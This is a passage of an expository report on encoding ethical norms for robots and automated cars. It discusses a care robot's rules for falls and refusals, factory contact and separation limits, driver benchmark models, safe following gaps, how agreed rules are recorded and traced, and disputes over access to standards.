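The unguided pair produced a tidy set of rules, mainly because the rules covered fewer capabilities. The pair with guidance but no software covered many more capabilities but could not keep 57 rules consistent by hand. The pairs with both guidance and software removed every defect in at most three rounds, although this took at least twice as long as guidance alone.

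The pattern is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. It involved four people, all co-authors. Each pair used the software on its second system, after practising on the first. The three methods also differed in who used them and on which system, so the lawyer and doctor may simply write more rules than the philosopher and psychologist. Nobody checked whether the 19 unguided rules were too weak, the most likely defect in a short list.

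GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so a current model would probably make fewer wrong suggestions. There is less evidence on language models as assistants for repairing rules. Calinescu and colleagues mention a 2025 tool that uses a language model to help people understand and fix the defects that SLEEC-TK finds, but they give no results. Such a tool is worth testing carefully, because a tired group could easily be persuaded by a fluent explanation to accept a repair like the one-minute ban without noticing how it affects the resident's refusal.

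### When the disagreement is about values

A checker can show that two rules are incompatible, but not which one should take priority. The easiest way to make R3 pass both checks is to delete the exception for people who refuse. The robot would then call after every fall, the conflict with the fire rule would disappear, and an unconscious person would get help. The software would not flag this change unless somebody had listed calling against a person's wishes as a harm.

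People can also disagree when each person's rules are consistent. The carer who wants a call after every fall and the resident who wants no call after a refusal could each write a rule set that passes every check. More analysis won't settle their dispute, and if a panel votes on one rule at a time, the resulting set can be inconsistent. The group has roughly five options.

One way to settle a conflict is to rank the values. The priority for the fire rule does this, and it works because it applies to one specific situation. General rankings are riskier. Townsend and colleagues (2025) point out that even avoiding harm should not always come first, because the harm may be negligible while the interference with someone's autonomy is serious. They also warn against simply adding up the considerations on each side.

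It can look for a compromise that gives each side part of what it wants. For example, the robot could accept a refusal but ask again every ten minutes, or contact a neighbour the resident has chosen instead of the emergency services. This works well when people care about different things, such as avoiding hospital and avoiding hours on the floor, but badly when the compromise merely splits a number. A two-minute ban, halfway between one minute and three, might satisfy neither the carer nor the resident.

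The robot can refer the decision to a person at the time. A human responder can notice confusion or fear that the robot would miss. But a referral needs someone to answer it, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if nobody answers in time. Contacting a responder is also part of what the fallen resident refused, so the resident should agree beforehand on who the responder will be.

Referral is also an option for conflicts that nobody foresaw. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution* (2025) sets out five steps for an agent that meets one while it is working:

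1. Recognise that the conflict is new.
2. Work out what kind of conflict it is.
3. Look for other information that might matter.
4. Propose and compare possible actions, and choose one.
5. Carry it out and check whether the conflict is resolved.

The fourth step is the difficult one, because the machine makes a choice that Townsend and colleagues reserve for people. If the conflict is about values and there is time, a care robot's safest choice is usually to ask someone. If there is no time, the robot needs a default that people agreed on in advance.

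The group can also avoid the conflict by narrowing how the system is used. Engineers already define an operating domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. Rakow and colleagues (2025) propose including values in this definition, with goals in order of priority and a statement of when control must pass to a person. A care provider could, for example, supply ALMI only to residents who have decided in advance what it should do if they fall and refuse help. It could also remove fall detection and leave the robot to help with cooking, which would remove the conflict from the robot's rules but would not help a resident who falls.

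Finally, the group can cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues regard this as a positive outcome if the stakeholders cannot agree, if a necessary capability is too expensive or impossible to build, or if the robot is no longer useful without the objectionable capabilities. They are right that a process is a weak safeguard if it can never end in refusal. But cancelling also has consequences, because people will go on falling at home without the robot. Before cancelling, the group should compare the robot with the care that residents would otherwise get, which may be an alarm button that many of them don't press.

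## Setting numerical limits for acceptable behaviour

Calinescu and colleagues shortened ALMI's ban on emergency calls from four minutes to one, which reduced its conflict with the fire rule. A resident, a nurse and a fire officer might each have preferred a different limit, and none of them would have had much data to base it on.

Committees that write standards for factory robots and automated cars have spent years turning "safe distance", "gentle contact" and "competent driver" into numbers, partly by measuring and partly by deciding whom to protect and how much risk to accept. Readers often struggle to tell how much of a finished number is measurement and how much is judgement.

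### The distance between a robot and a worker

A factory robot can work without a fence if sensors track the people nearby and the robot stops before it can reach them. ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, gives a formula for the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. The US standards institute, NIST, was on the team that prepared this part. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula as a sum of six distances:

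Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops.
- Sr is how far the robot moves before it reacts.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while stopping.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Zd and Zr are margins for errors in locating the person and the robot.

If the sensors don't measure the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a walking speed from another machine-safety standard. Someone who runs or trips towards the robot could move faster.

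*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates the distance for a common robot arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds, and then takes another 100 milliseconds and 50 mm to stop.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.6 × (0.004 + 0.100) | 0.166 |
| Robot before reacting | 5 × 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Robot while stopping | Given | 0.050 |
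| Error in the robot's position | Given | 0.00005 |
| Total, before the margins for the sensor | | 0.236 |

The resulting distance is roughly the length of a forearm, but two of the inputs look optimistic. An arm that slows steadily from 5 m/s to a standstill in 100 milliseconds travels 250 mm, not 50 mm. The reaction time covers only two cycles of the robot's controller, which leaves no time for a sensor to detect the person. If detection and reaction together took 100 milliseconds, and the arm needed 250 mm to stop, the distance would be 1.07 metres.

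*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a separation distance of about 0.8 metres for a small arm that moves at only 0.5 m/s. But its system measures from the robot's base, and an outstretched arm could be much closer to the person than that. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses half the robot's top speed to account for deceleration. That is reasonable while the robot is stopping, but it is still moving at full speed before it reacts.

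### How hard a robot may touch someone

Some robots may touch people as long as the force and pressure stay low. ISO/TS 15066 lists limits for 29 points on the body. It distinguishes clamping, where the body part is trapped, from impact, where it can move away. Its stated aim is to keep all contact from going beyond the onset of pain.

German accident insurers and safety bodies did much of the groundwork for numerical limits. KAN (2014), a German safety standards body, had the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg review research published in German and English since 1945. The insurers' association also paid for an experiment at the University of Mainz, which DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises. The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. A machine pressed a small square plunger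 with rounded edges against each of 29 points on the body, steadily increasing the force until the person pressed a button to signal pain. The researchers repeated this three times.

Pain thresholds varied widely between people. The median on the chewing muscle was 15 newtons (N), about the weight of a 1.5 kg bag, but a tenth of people felt pain by 9 N and another tenth felt none below 26 N. The median on the pad of the index finger was 58 N. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, and age made little difference.

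Selected pressure values from this experiment went into ISO/TS 15066, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) explains that these values supplied only some of the specification's limits. The Mainz plunger had fairly sharp edges and pressed slowly, so its results apply to clamping by parts with similar edges. The limits for blunt parts and impacts were estimates from earlier literature, and the committee meant to replace them when it had better data.

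The committee also had to decide what share of people the limits should protect from pain. Behrens and colleagues report that the clamping limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds. Three quarters of people have a threshold below that level, so they would feel at least slight pain from a contact at the limit. To protect nine people in ten, the committee would have had to use the 10th percentile, which would have made the limits much lower. The choice of percentile affects the limits more than any error in the measuring equipment, but it is hardly apparent from the phrase "the onset of pain".

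Behrens and colleagues ran new tests on 112 people to replace the estimates. They left out the neck because doctors feared nerve damage. For clamping, they used a machine much like the one in Mainz. For impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum at each person, raising its speed in small steps until the person reported pain. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones during the impact tests so that they couldn't tense up beforehand. The impact limits were on average 1.8 times the clamping limits for blunt parts and 2.8 times for sharper ones.

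They then proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male, again at the 75th percentile. For a blunt part pressing on the breastbone, the proposed limit is 80 N. Their statistical model implies that about 61% of men and 93% of women would already feel pain at that force. A mostly female workforce would need a lower limit for the same protection.

The Mainz pressures may also be too high. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz test on 11 people and estimated a 90th percentile of 49 N/cm² for the abdomen, compared with 335 in Mainz. Their sample was small, but a study of 90 men also produced values much closer to theirs than to Mainz's. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* likewise found that pain began below the limits in ISO/TS 15066 but became unbearable only above them. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people,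 attributes the large differences between studies to different contact conditions.

The limits probably prevent injury in healthy adults. The Mainz researchers counted 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, and Behrens and colleagues saw no injuries. Early studies suggest that bruising and swelling start at about three times the force that first causes pain. The evidence is much weaker for the people a care robot would touch, and DGUV warns that the Mainz results do not readily transfer to sick people.

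### What changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared its 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition listed ways for people and robots to share a workspace but gave almost no detail, so engineers had to combine it with ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition absorbs that document:

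- The separation formula is now in a binding annex.
- The contact limits keep their old values. Their annex is still only informative, but the binding text refers to it.
- Engineers must measure the forces and pressures of contact, and must specifically assess the risk of contact with the face and head.
- The instruction handbook must state the contact limits, contact areas and moving masses.

The contact limits did not change, which is a little surprising because, according to DGUV (2019), accident insurers had supported further research at Fraunhofer partly to supply refined limits for the revision of ISO/TS 15066. Mandatory measurement is still an improvement, because engineers can no longer rely on calculation alone.

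The standard does not cover ALMI or the dressing robot, because its first part excludes health-care robots, consumer products for the home, and service robots that interact with the public. A team building a care robot would need its own evidence about frail people instead of relying on the factory limits.

### The competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway without the driver supervising them, at first only up to 60 km/h. The text, which Lexploria reproduces, sets some specific requirements. In other conditions, the car must limit the risk of a collision at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex turns this person into a simulation. When a slower car cuts in from the next lane, the simulated driver does the following:

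1. Ignore the other car while it stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its lane.
2. Once it goes further, take 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Take another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. Build up to a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds, but only if a collision is less than two seconds away at current speeds.

At 60 km/h, the driver's car covers about 19 metres during the second and third steps. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated car should avoid it too.

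Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation gives no source for these values. Some of the background is in a document from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members make cars that have to pass such tests. The values may still be right, and the developers did use observations of real drivers, but regulators should want someone independent to check them.

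Experts have described the model differently. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, describe the perception step as a distance. Their driver perceives the risk once the other car has moved a further 0.72 metres sideways. The car covers that distance in 0.4 seconds, the perception time that Olleja and colleagues describe, only if it moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. At half that speed, the driver takes 0.8 seconds to perceive the risk.

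The regulation also has a simpler test for cut-ins, based on a machine's abilities. It assumes that the automated car reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², so the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than the difference in speed (in m/s) divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car 10 km/h, the threshold is about 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 metres. The test applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

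### The braking assumption behind a safe gap

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology that belonged to Intel. It starts from how much room a car needs. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, argues that nobody could drive at all if they had to prepare for the worst thing every other driver might do. Drivers therefore make "reasonable" assumptions about the worst case, and RSS turns these into formulas. The minimum gap behind another car is

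d = vr·t + a·t²/2 + (vr + a·t)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)

Here vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula is based on a case in which the front car suddenly brakes at up to bmax. The rear car takes a time t to respond, during which it might be accelerating at a, and then brakes at bmin or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

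Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², bmin = 4 m/s² and bmax = 8 m/s². The gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The table shows the gap under other assumptions. The last row uses the values from Mattas and colleagues' simulations.

| t (s) | a (m/s²) | bmin (m/s²) | bmax (m/s²) | Gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 m |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 36.3 m |
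| 0.75 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 23.8 m |

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as rules that are mathematically proven to prevent collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that the rule for following another car is safe and optimal within its model. The proof is valid for every row of the table. It guarantees that the cars won't collide if the assumptions hold, but it can't show whether a car on worn tyres in the rain can brake at 6 m/s².

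Choosing the assumed braking is therefore a value judgement. Choosing 4 m/s² protects passengers even when the brakes or the road are poor, while choosing 6 m/s² means accepting more risk in those conditions so that more people can use the road. If every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour under the first assumption and about 1,800 under the second. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes these parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

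Regulation 157 requires a minimum following distance of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. At that speed, the RSS formula gives 44 metres with the assumptions in the first row and 29 with those in the second. The regulators' figure is therefore close to the result of the less cautious assumptions, although they did not express it as an assumption about braking.

IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists what a safety model must assume about how other road users could reasonably be expected to behave in a set of common driving situations, such as how hard the car in front might brake or how quickly someone might drift sideways. It applies to RSS and competing models. Having a list makes developers less likely to forget an assumption and helps reviewers find the assumptions a model makes.

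But IEEE 2846 does not set the values. Two companies could both comply while one assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and the other assumes 8 m/s². With the other values as in the first row, their cars would keep gaps of about 48 and 56.5 metres. Someone still has to decide which gap is acceptable, and a regulator is better placed to do so than the company that benefits from the smaller one.

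### Comparing the driver models

Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre ran Regulation 157's two models and RSS through the same simulated cut-ins. They also tested their own Fuzzy Safety Model, which predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes gently at first if a risk is developing. In the low-speed tests, the other car started 1 to 60 metres ahead and moved sideways at 0.1 to 1.8 m/s.

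The two models from the regulation gave similar results. They react only when a collision is close, so they crashed in some cases where the other car started far ahead and drifted over slowly. RSS and the fuzzy model avoided these crashes by braking earlier. Drone recordings of German motorways show that real drivers can also brake early. In three examples, the driver began slowing a few seconds before the other car reached the lane marking.

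Regulation 157 now includes the fuzzy model as a second benchmark for a competent and careful driver. The two benchmarks can give conflicting results on whether a collision was avoidable, and a manufacturer could be tempted to cite whichever suits it.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in, taken from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They removed the real driver's braking from each recording and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

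| | First model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Median timing compared with the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The three crashes happened when the other car moved across quickly. The real drivers avoided all three, but the first model takes the same time to react however urgent the situation is. The fuzzy model, by contrast, sometimes brakes too early. It braked more than two seconds before the real driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

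The real drivers were not an ideal comparison group either. Two thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were probably average or slightly worse. This strengthens the case against the first model, because a careful driver should do better than they did. The implication for the fuzzy model is less clear, since a careful driver might well brake earlier, though probably not for every small movement in the next lane. Results from 38 cut-ins on American roads also can't establish how a model would perform in other situations or countries.

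If a benchmark driver model responds too slowly, regulators may approve a car that crashes where a good driver would not. If it brakes unrealistically early, it can make a collision look avoidable when no human could have avoided it. UN guidance for a broader regulation on automated driving is now less tied to a single model. Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers are expected to explain how they apply the general concept of a competent and careful driver, and no approach is presumed better than another. This avoids writing a bad number into law, but leaves more for each approval body to judge.

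### Benchmarks for the whole system

A car could pass every cut-in test and still be more dangerous overall than the drivers it replaces. Someone therefore has to decide how safe the whole system should be and what to compare it with.

| Benchmark | Best argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Saves lives soonest, since any improvement counts | The average includes drunk and distracted drivers |
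| Careful driver | Matches what people already expect of one another on the road | Nobody has measured this driver well |
| Best available technology | Nobody dies because a company chose cheaper equipment | The standard keeps moving and may favour one supplier |
| Overall reduction in harm | Measures what the policy is meant to achieve | Can hide a shift of risk from one group to another |

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to defend if automated cars replace a random selection of drivers, but the drivers they replace may not be representative. Suppose careful drivers crash half as often as average ones. An automated car that crashes 20% less often than the average driver would then increase a careful driver's risk of crashing by 60%. Careful drivers would have good reason to refuse it, even if the country as a whole benefited.

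A careful driver is a better benchmark for judging particular situations, because it compares the system's behaviour with what a person could reasonably have done. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues report that Britain has adopted the careful and competent driver as its minimum standard. But this standard may be too lenient on machines. A car with radar and cameras on every side should not be excused for missing a hazard just because a person would have been facing the other way.

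Requiring the best available technology would correct this. If one manufacturer's system can detect a pedestrian in the dark, a regulator could ask why another's can't. But a strict requirement would block cheaper systems that are already much safer than human drivers, keeping more people behind the wheel in the meantime.

The German ethics commission's condition for licensing self-driving cars was that they cause less harm than human drivers. This condition has the clearest link to lives saved, but it is very hard to prove in advance that a car meets it. Mattas and colleagues cite an estimate that human drivers have a fatal crash once in 3.4 million hours, and another that 100 test cars would have to drive day and night for about 225 years to demonstrate an improvement. New software could mean starting the test again. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving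 cars using railway experience* (Filip, Capua and colleagues, 2022) proposes deriving an overall target from what trains and aircraft already achieve. This gives a definite number, but proving that a car meets it is no easier.

A total can also hide who bears the risk. If automated cars cut total deaths from 100 to 70 a year while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 25, they would meet the target, but more people who never chose to use them would die. Combining the benchmarks therefore seems best. A regulator could compare a car's behaviour in specific situations with a careful driver's, allow for what good sensors can do, and then check total harm in service separately for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists.

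### When a cautious limit creates a hazard

Settling a dispute over a number by choosing the most cautious value can cause accidents. In Mattas and colleagues' simulations, the automated car crashed under RSS in some cases where it avoided a crash under every other model. In these cases, a much slower car was close ahead in the next lane and drifting slowly into the automated car's lane. If the automated car had kept its speed, it would have passed before their paths crossed. RSS made it brake, so it was still alongside when the other car moved over.

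Large gaps can have a similar effect. Human drivers will probably pull into a 56-metre space on a busy motorway, which makes the gap too small again and forces the automated car to brake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* warns that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

Cautious limits usually make robots slower. Behrens and colleagues expect this of limits set at the onset of pain, and ask whether future standards should allow slightly more severe contact. Hartmann and colleagues think that faster work will often still need separation monitoring or fences. But people are tempted to bypass guards that get in their way, and DGUV hopes that robots people can work beside will reduce this temptation. If a contact limit is so strict that a factory returns to fences, workers who bypass them could be exposed to a much faster robot.

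Before a group agrees on a limit, it should work out and test what happens if the number is too high or too low. For ALMI, that means asking how many residents would be harmed by waiting four minutes for help, and how many would switch the robot off if it called for help after one minute.

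## Recording what was agreed, and why

Once a group agrees on a limit, someone has to record both the limit and the reasons for it. Otherwise, an engineer who joins the project later will find a one-minute ban on emergency calls in ALMI's software and won't know whether it came from evidence about falls, a resident's wishes or a clash with the fire rule. The engineer may be afraid to change it, or may change it without realising what it protects.

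### Which document to use

The type of document affects who can change the agreement later and whom it binds.

| Form | Who can change it | Whether it binds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Yes, everyone it covers | Anyone, though it may refer to standards that cost money |
| Statutory guidance, such as the UK Highway Code | The public authority that the statute names | Usually indirectly: a court can take a breach into account | Anyone |
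| Consensus standard, such as ISO 10218 | The committee responsible, usually at a scheduled review | Only if a law, contract or regulator requires it | Usually only buyers |
| Industry code of practice | The trade or professional body that wrote it | Members who accept it; a court may also treat it as evidence of good practice | Usually anyone |
| Contract or operating procedure | The parties to the contract; the organisation that runs the procedure | The parties; the organisation's staff | The parties; the staff |
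| Project rule set | The project team | Nobody, until a contract, procedure or approval refers to it | The team, unless it publishes the rules |

In practice, it is often less clear whether a standard is binding. In the EU, a product that meets a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching law. EUROGIP's *Free access to European harmonised technical standards* notes that manufacturers don't have to apply these standards, but most do because this is the main route to the CE mark. A small company that can't afford to prove safety another way may feel it has no choice.

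A single norm may need several of these documents. In the case of the fallen resident, the law protects the right to refuse treatment, the project rule set states when the robot calls, and the care provider's contract can require someone to answer.

Numbers that will probably change belong in a document that is quick to change. The European Commission puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). A project team could change its own rule set in an afternoon, but rules that are so easy to change give residents less protection, so the contract should oblige the provider to tell residents before changing them. It also helps to state which document prevails if two conflict. Nobody had done this clearly for the crew at Überlingen.

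### What a record should contain

A useful record gives the rule in plain language and in a form that software can read. It explains the principle behind the rule and gives the evidence for any numbers in it. It also states who was consulted, who disagreed, who is accountable for the rule, when the group agreed on it, what gaps remain and what would trigger a review.

A reviewer needs a record of the disagreements and gaps to know where to look first, though teams will be tempted to leave them out because they make an agreement look weak. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, does some of this well in its free guidance on assuring autonomous systems. The document includes a change history, reasons for the changes, and lists of known issues and contributors. It explains that experience on real projects led the working group to reword one objective, which made another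 unnecessary. It also states that the objectives are not yet "proven through use".

The record below is for ALMI's revised fall rule. The rule and its history come from Calinescu and colleagues, who give no owner, date, dissent or review conditions, so the entries marked "Example" are made up.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Name and version | R3′, which replaces R3 |
| Rule in plain language | When the robot detects a person on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes. If the person responds but does not agree to a call, the robot instead makes no call for one minute. After that it may call, but does not have to. |
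| Machine-readable rule | Trigger: `HumanOnFloor`. Response: `CallEmergencySupport`. Deadline: 4 min. Unless: `userResponsive` and not `humanAssents`. Replacement: no `CallEmergencySupport` for 1 min. |
| Source principles | Avoiding harm, for the call; autonomy, for the exception, with assent as its stand-in |
| People consulted | Potential users and carers at a Barcelona Alzheimer's centre helped to define the task. Calinescu and colleagues do not say whether they saw this rule. |
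| Evidence for the numbers | Four minutes: none given. One minute: chosen to reduce a conflict with the fire rule, not from evidence about falls. |
| Reasons for the last change | The old ban lasted four minutes, which could block a call about a fire, and it also applied to unconscious people. |
| Dissent | Example: a resident wanted a refusal to stand until she changed her mind. A carer wanted a call after every fall. |
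| Known gaps | Nothing says what happens after the minute. The rule can still conflict with the fire rule if the alarm sounds shortly before the fall. A deaf person may count as unresponsive. |
| Accountable owner | Example: the care provider's head of clinical safety, by name |
| Date agreed | Example: 1 December 2026 |
| Conditions for review | Example: after six months, or at once if someone comes to harm after a refusal or the fall detector changes |

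The weakest entry in the record is the evidence for its numbers. Four minutes may be a sensible limit, but Fleming and Brayne's study of falls can't confirm it, because the long waits it reported lasted an hour or more. Without this entry, another team could copy the figure and assume someone had tested it.

### Plain language or formal notation

A record needs each rule in English that residents and carers can understand before they approve it, and in a formal version with a single exact meaning for the checker. The two versions can differ, as they did for the medication rules discussed earlier and do for the fall rule. Calinescu and colleagues say the software that enforces R3′ prevents a call unless the person assents, except when something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm.

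| Situation | Formal rules | Description of the software |
|---|---|---|
| The person responds and refuses | No call for one minute | No call, with no time limit |
| The person is unconscious | Call within four minutes | No call |
| The person refuses, and a smoke alarm sounds 30 seconds later | No call until the minute ends, then a call within 90 seconds | The robot may call at once |

The description is probably just shortened, but a system built from it would leave an unconscious person on the floor, which is the defect the repair removed. A table like this one can catch such differences with little effort. The group agrees on what should happen in a few cases, and someone then checks both versions against them.

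If the versions still differ, the plain-language one should usually prevail, because it is what people agreed to. But if its wording is too vague to settle the question, the group, not the programmer, has to decide what it meant.

Translating law into code loses more. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise choice alone doesn't show otherwise. To overturn the presumption, someone has to show that the person can't understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. ALMI's rule reduces all this to whether the person responded and whether they agreed. ALMI is meant for people with mild cognitive impairments, but it treats a confused resident who says "no" the same as one who has thought carefully about going to hospital, whereas a paramedic could ask a few more questions.

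Lawmakers can also leave a word such as "reasonable" open and let a court judge unusual cases afterwards, but a programmer has to define it in advance. Time causes a similar problem. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot senses and decides in fractions of a second. Someone therefore has to specify whether a refusal on Monday still counts when the person falls again on Tuesday. The record should list what the translation left out and name the lawyer who accepted those omissions.

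### Tracing a rule in both directions

Traceability is the ability to follow the links between a principle, the rules based on it and the tests of those rules. For the fall rule, the forward path runs from autonomy to assent, then to the exception for refusals, the robot's ability to ask and listen, the software that does this, and its test results. Someone who changes the rule can follow this path to see which tests to repeat.

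The backward path starts from a result. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it deals with a fall, so it calls for help too late. A tester who saw only the delay might class it as a minor scheduling fault. By following the links back to the fall rule and the duty to avoid harm, the tester would see that the delay could leave an injured person waiting.

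An auditor follows the links both ways and looks for places where they stop. ALMI is a research prototype, so nobody should expect complete records, but its published rules and checks illustrate four kinds of break:

| What is missing | Example from ALMI | What the auditor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for a principle | The robot's camera raises privacy concerns, but none of the three sample rules covers privacy | Does another rule cover it, or did everyone forget? |
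| A principle for a rule | The smoke-alarm rule has no stated principle | Is the reason obvious, or has it been lost? |
| A test for a rule | The published check used the fall rule from before its repair | Can the robot recognise an unresponsive person? |
| A rule for a behaviour | The software lets a smoke alarm lift the ban on calls, but the revised rules don't mention this | Who agreed to it? |

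The missing test is the easiest to overlook, because the file contains a test result for the old fall rule. The late call would break the revised rule too, since the person in that example had agreed to a call. But if the robot had passed under the old rule, that result would not have shown how it treats someone who can't answer.

Calinescu and colleagues list traceability among the unsolved engineering problems because it requires linking a concept such as assent to a machine's low-level actions. A robot may use several components to interpret what someone said as "no", and any of them could be wrong. Even a complete trace doesn't show that each step is good.

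### Who can read the standards

If a record relies on a standard, an auditor has to read the standard to check the link. Standards bodies usually sell their documents, and argue that the sales pay for the work of developing them. ASTM, an American body, earns about 70% of its revenue this way, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). ASTM puts every standard through several rounds of voting and peer review, and reviews each one every five years. Governments benefit from this work because they can refer to a standard instead of writing detailed rules themselves. If the income disappeared, committees might depend even more on large firms.

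Critics reply that nobody should have to pay to read the law. In March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely accepted this argument for harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations had brought the case, and the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards they had requested. According to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC stressed that the judgment did not question their copyright, while the applicants' lawyers said it would require "a full reset" of the system.

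ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, then sued the European Commission in December 2024. They argued, among other things, that the Commission had not properly assessed whether the public interest extended to *international* standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) summarises another dispute over international standards, which the Court decided in April 2026. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted the authorities to check cigarettes against EU limits, which rely on ISO measurement methods. The Court held that the foundation must have free access to those methods, and that the EU must bear the cost of providing it. But the foundation had already seen the standards, so it could not insist on a different method, even though a Dutch court had found that the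 ISO method did not reflect how people actually smoke.

CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed this judgment too, again because it did not change copyright. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already supported letting people read harmonised standards for free. The remaining European dispute therefore seems mostly about who may copy the standards and who pays.

In the American case, UpCodes, a company that runs a free online library of building codes, had copied and posted ten ASTM standards that form part of local building law. ASTM asked for an order to stop this while the case continued. The appeals court refused in April 2026 because UpCodes was likely to succeed in arguing fair use. The court reasoned that UpCodes published the standards to show what the law is, while ASTM published them to set out best practice. Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative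 Use Clarifications* objects that claiming a lofty purpose isn't enough to justify copying. The ruling is preliminary, so ASTM could still win.

The case also shows why a record should name the edition of any standard it cites. ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards since the building code adopted them, so the legally binding versions of those nine were older than the ones ASTM recommended.

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation that would write free access into law and create dedicated repositories for standards developed under EU law. EUbusiness reports that the European Parliament and the Council still have to examine it. It seems right to make any standard the law relies on free to read, because people can't check compliance with a text they can't see. Free access will work better if public money replaces the lost sales revenue.

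Even a free standard may not explain how its committee chose the numbers, as the limits on robot contact show. On 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency about how standards bodies develop the EU's AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This could help outsiders learn who argued for a limit and why.

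## Checking that the system follows the rules

A robot can break even a well-recorded rule if the software, sensors or motors that carry it out fail. To check whether ALMI follows its fall rule, engineers can prove properties of a model of its design, run its software in a simulation, test the robot with people, or monitor it while it works. They should remove conflicts from the rule set before checking, since no robot can follow rules that contradict each other.

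| Check | What it can establish | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof on a model of the design | No sequence of events in the model breaks the rule | The model matches the real robot, including its sensors |
| Simulation | How the robot's software behaves in many situations, including dangerous ones | Simulated people, objects and sensors behave like real ones |
| Trials with people | How the whole robot behaves with these people in this place | Later users and places resemble those in the trial |
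| Monitoring during use | Whether the robot is following the rule now | The monitor gets correct information, early enough to act |

These methods trade coverage against realism. A model checker can explore every sequence of events in a model, but the model leaves out most of the physical robot. Trials use the real robot but allow only a limited number of attempts, and it would be unethical to ask frail people to fall during them.

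### Proving that a design follows the rules

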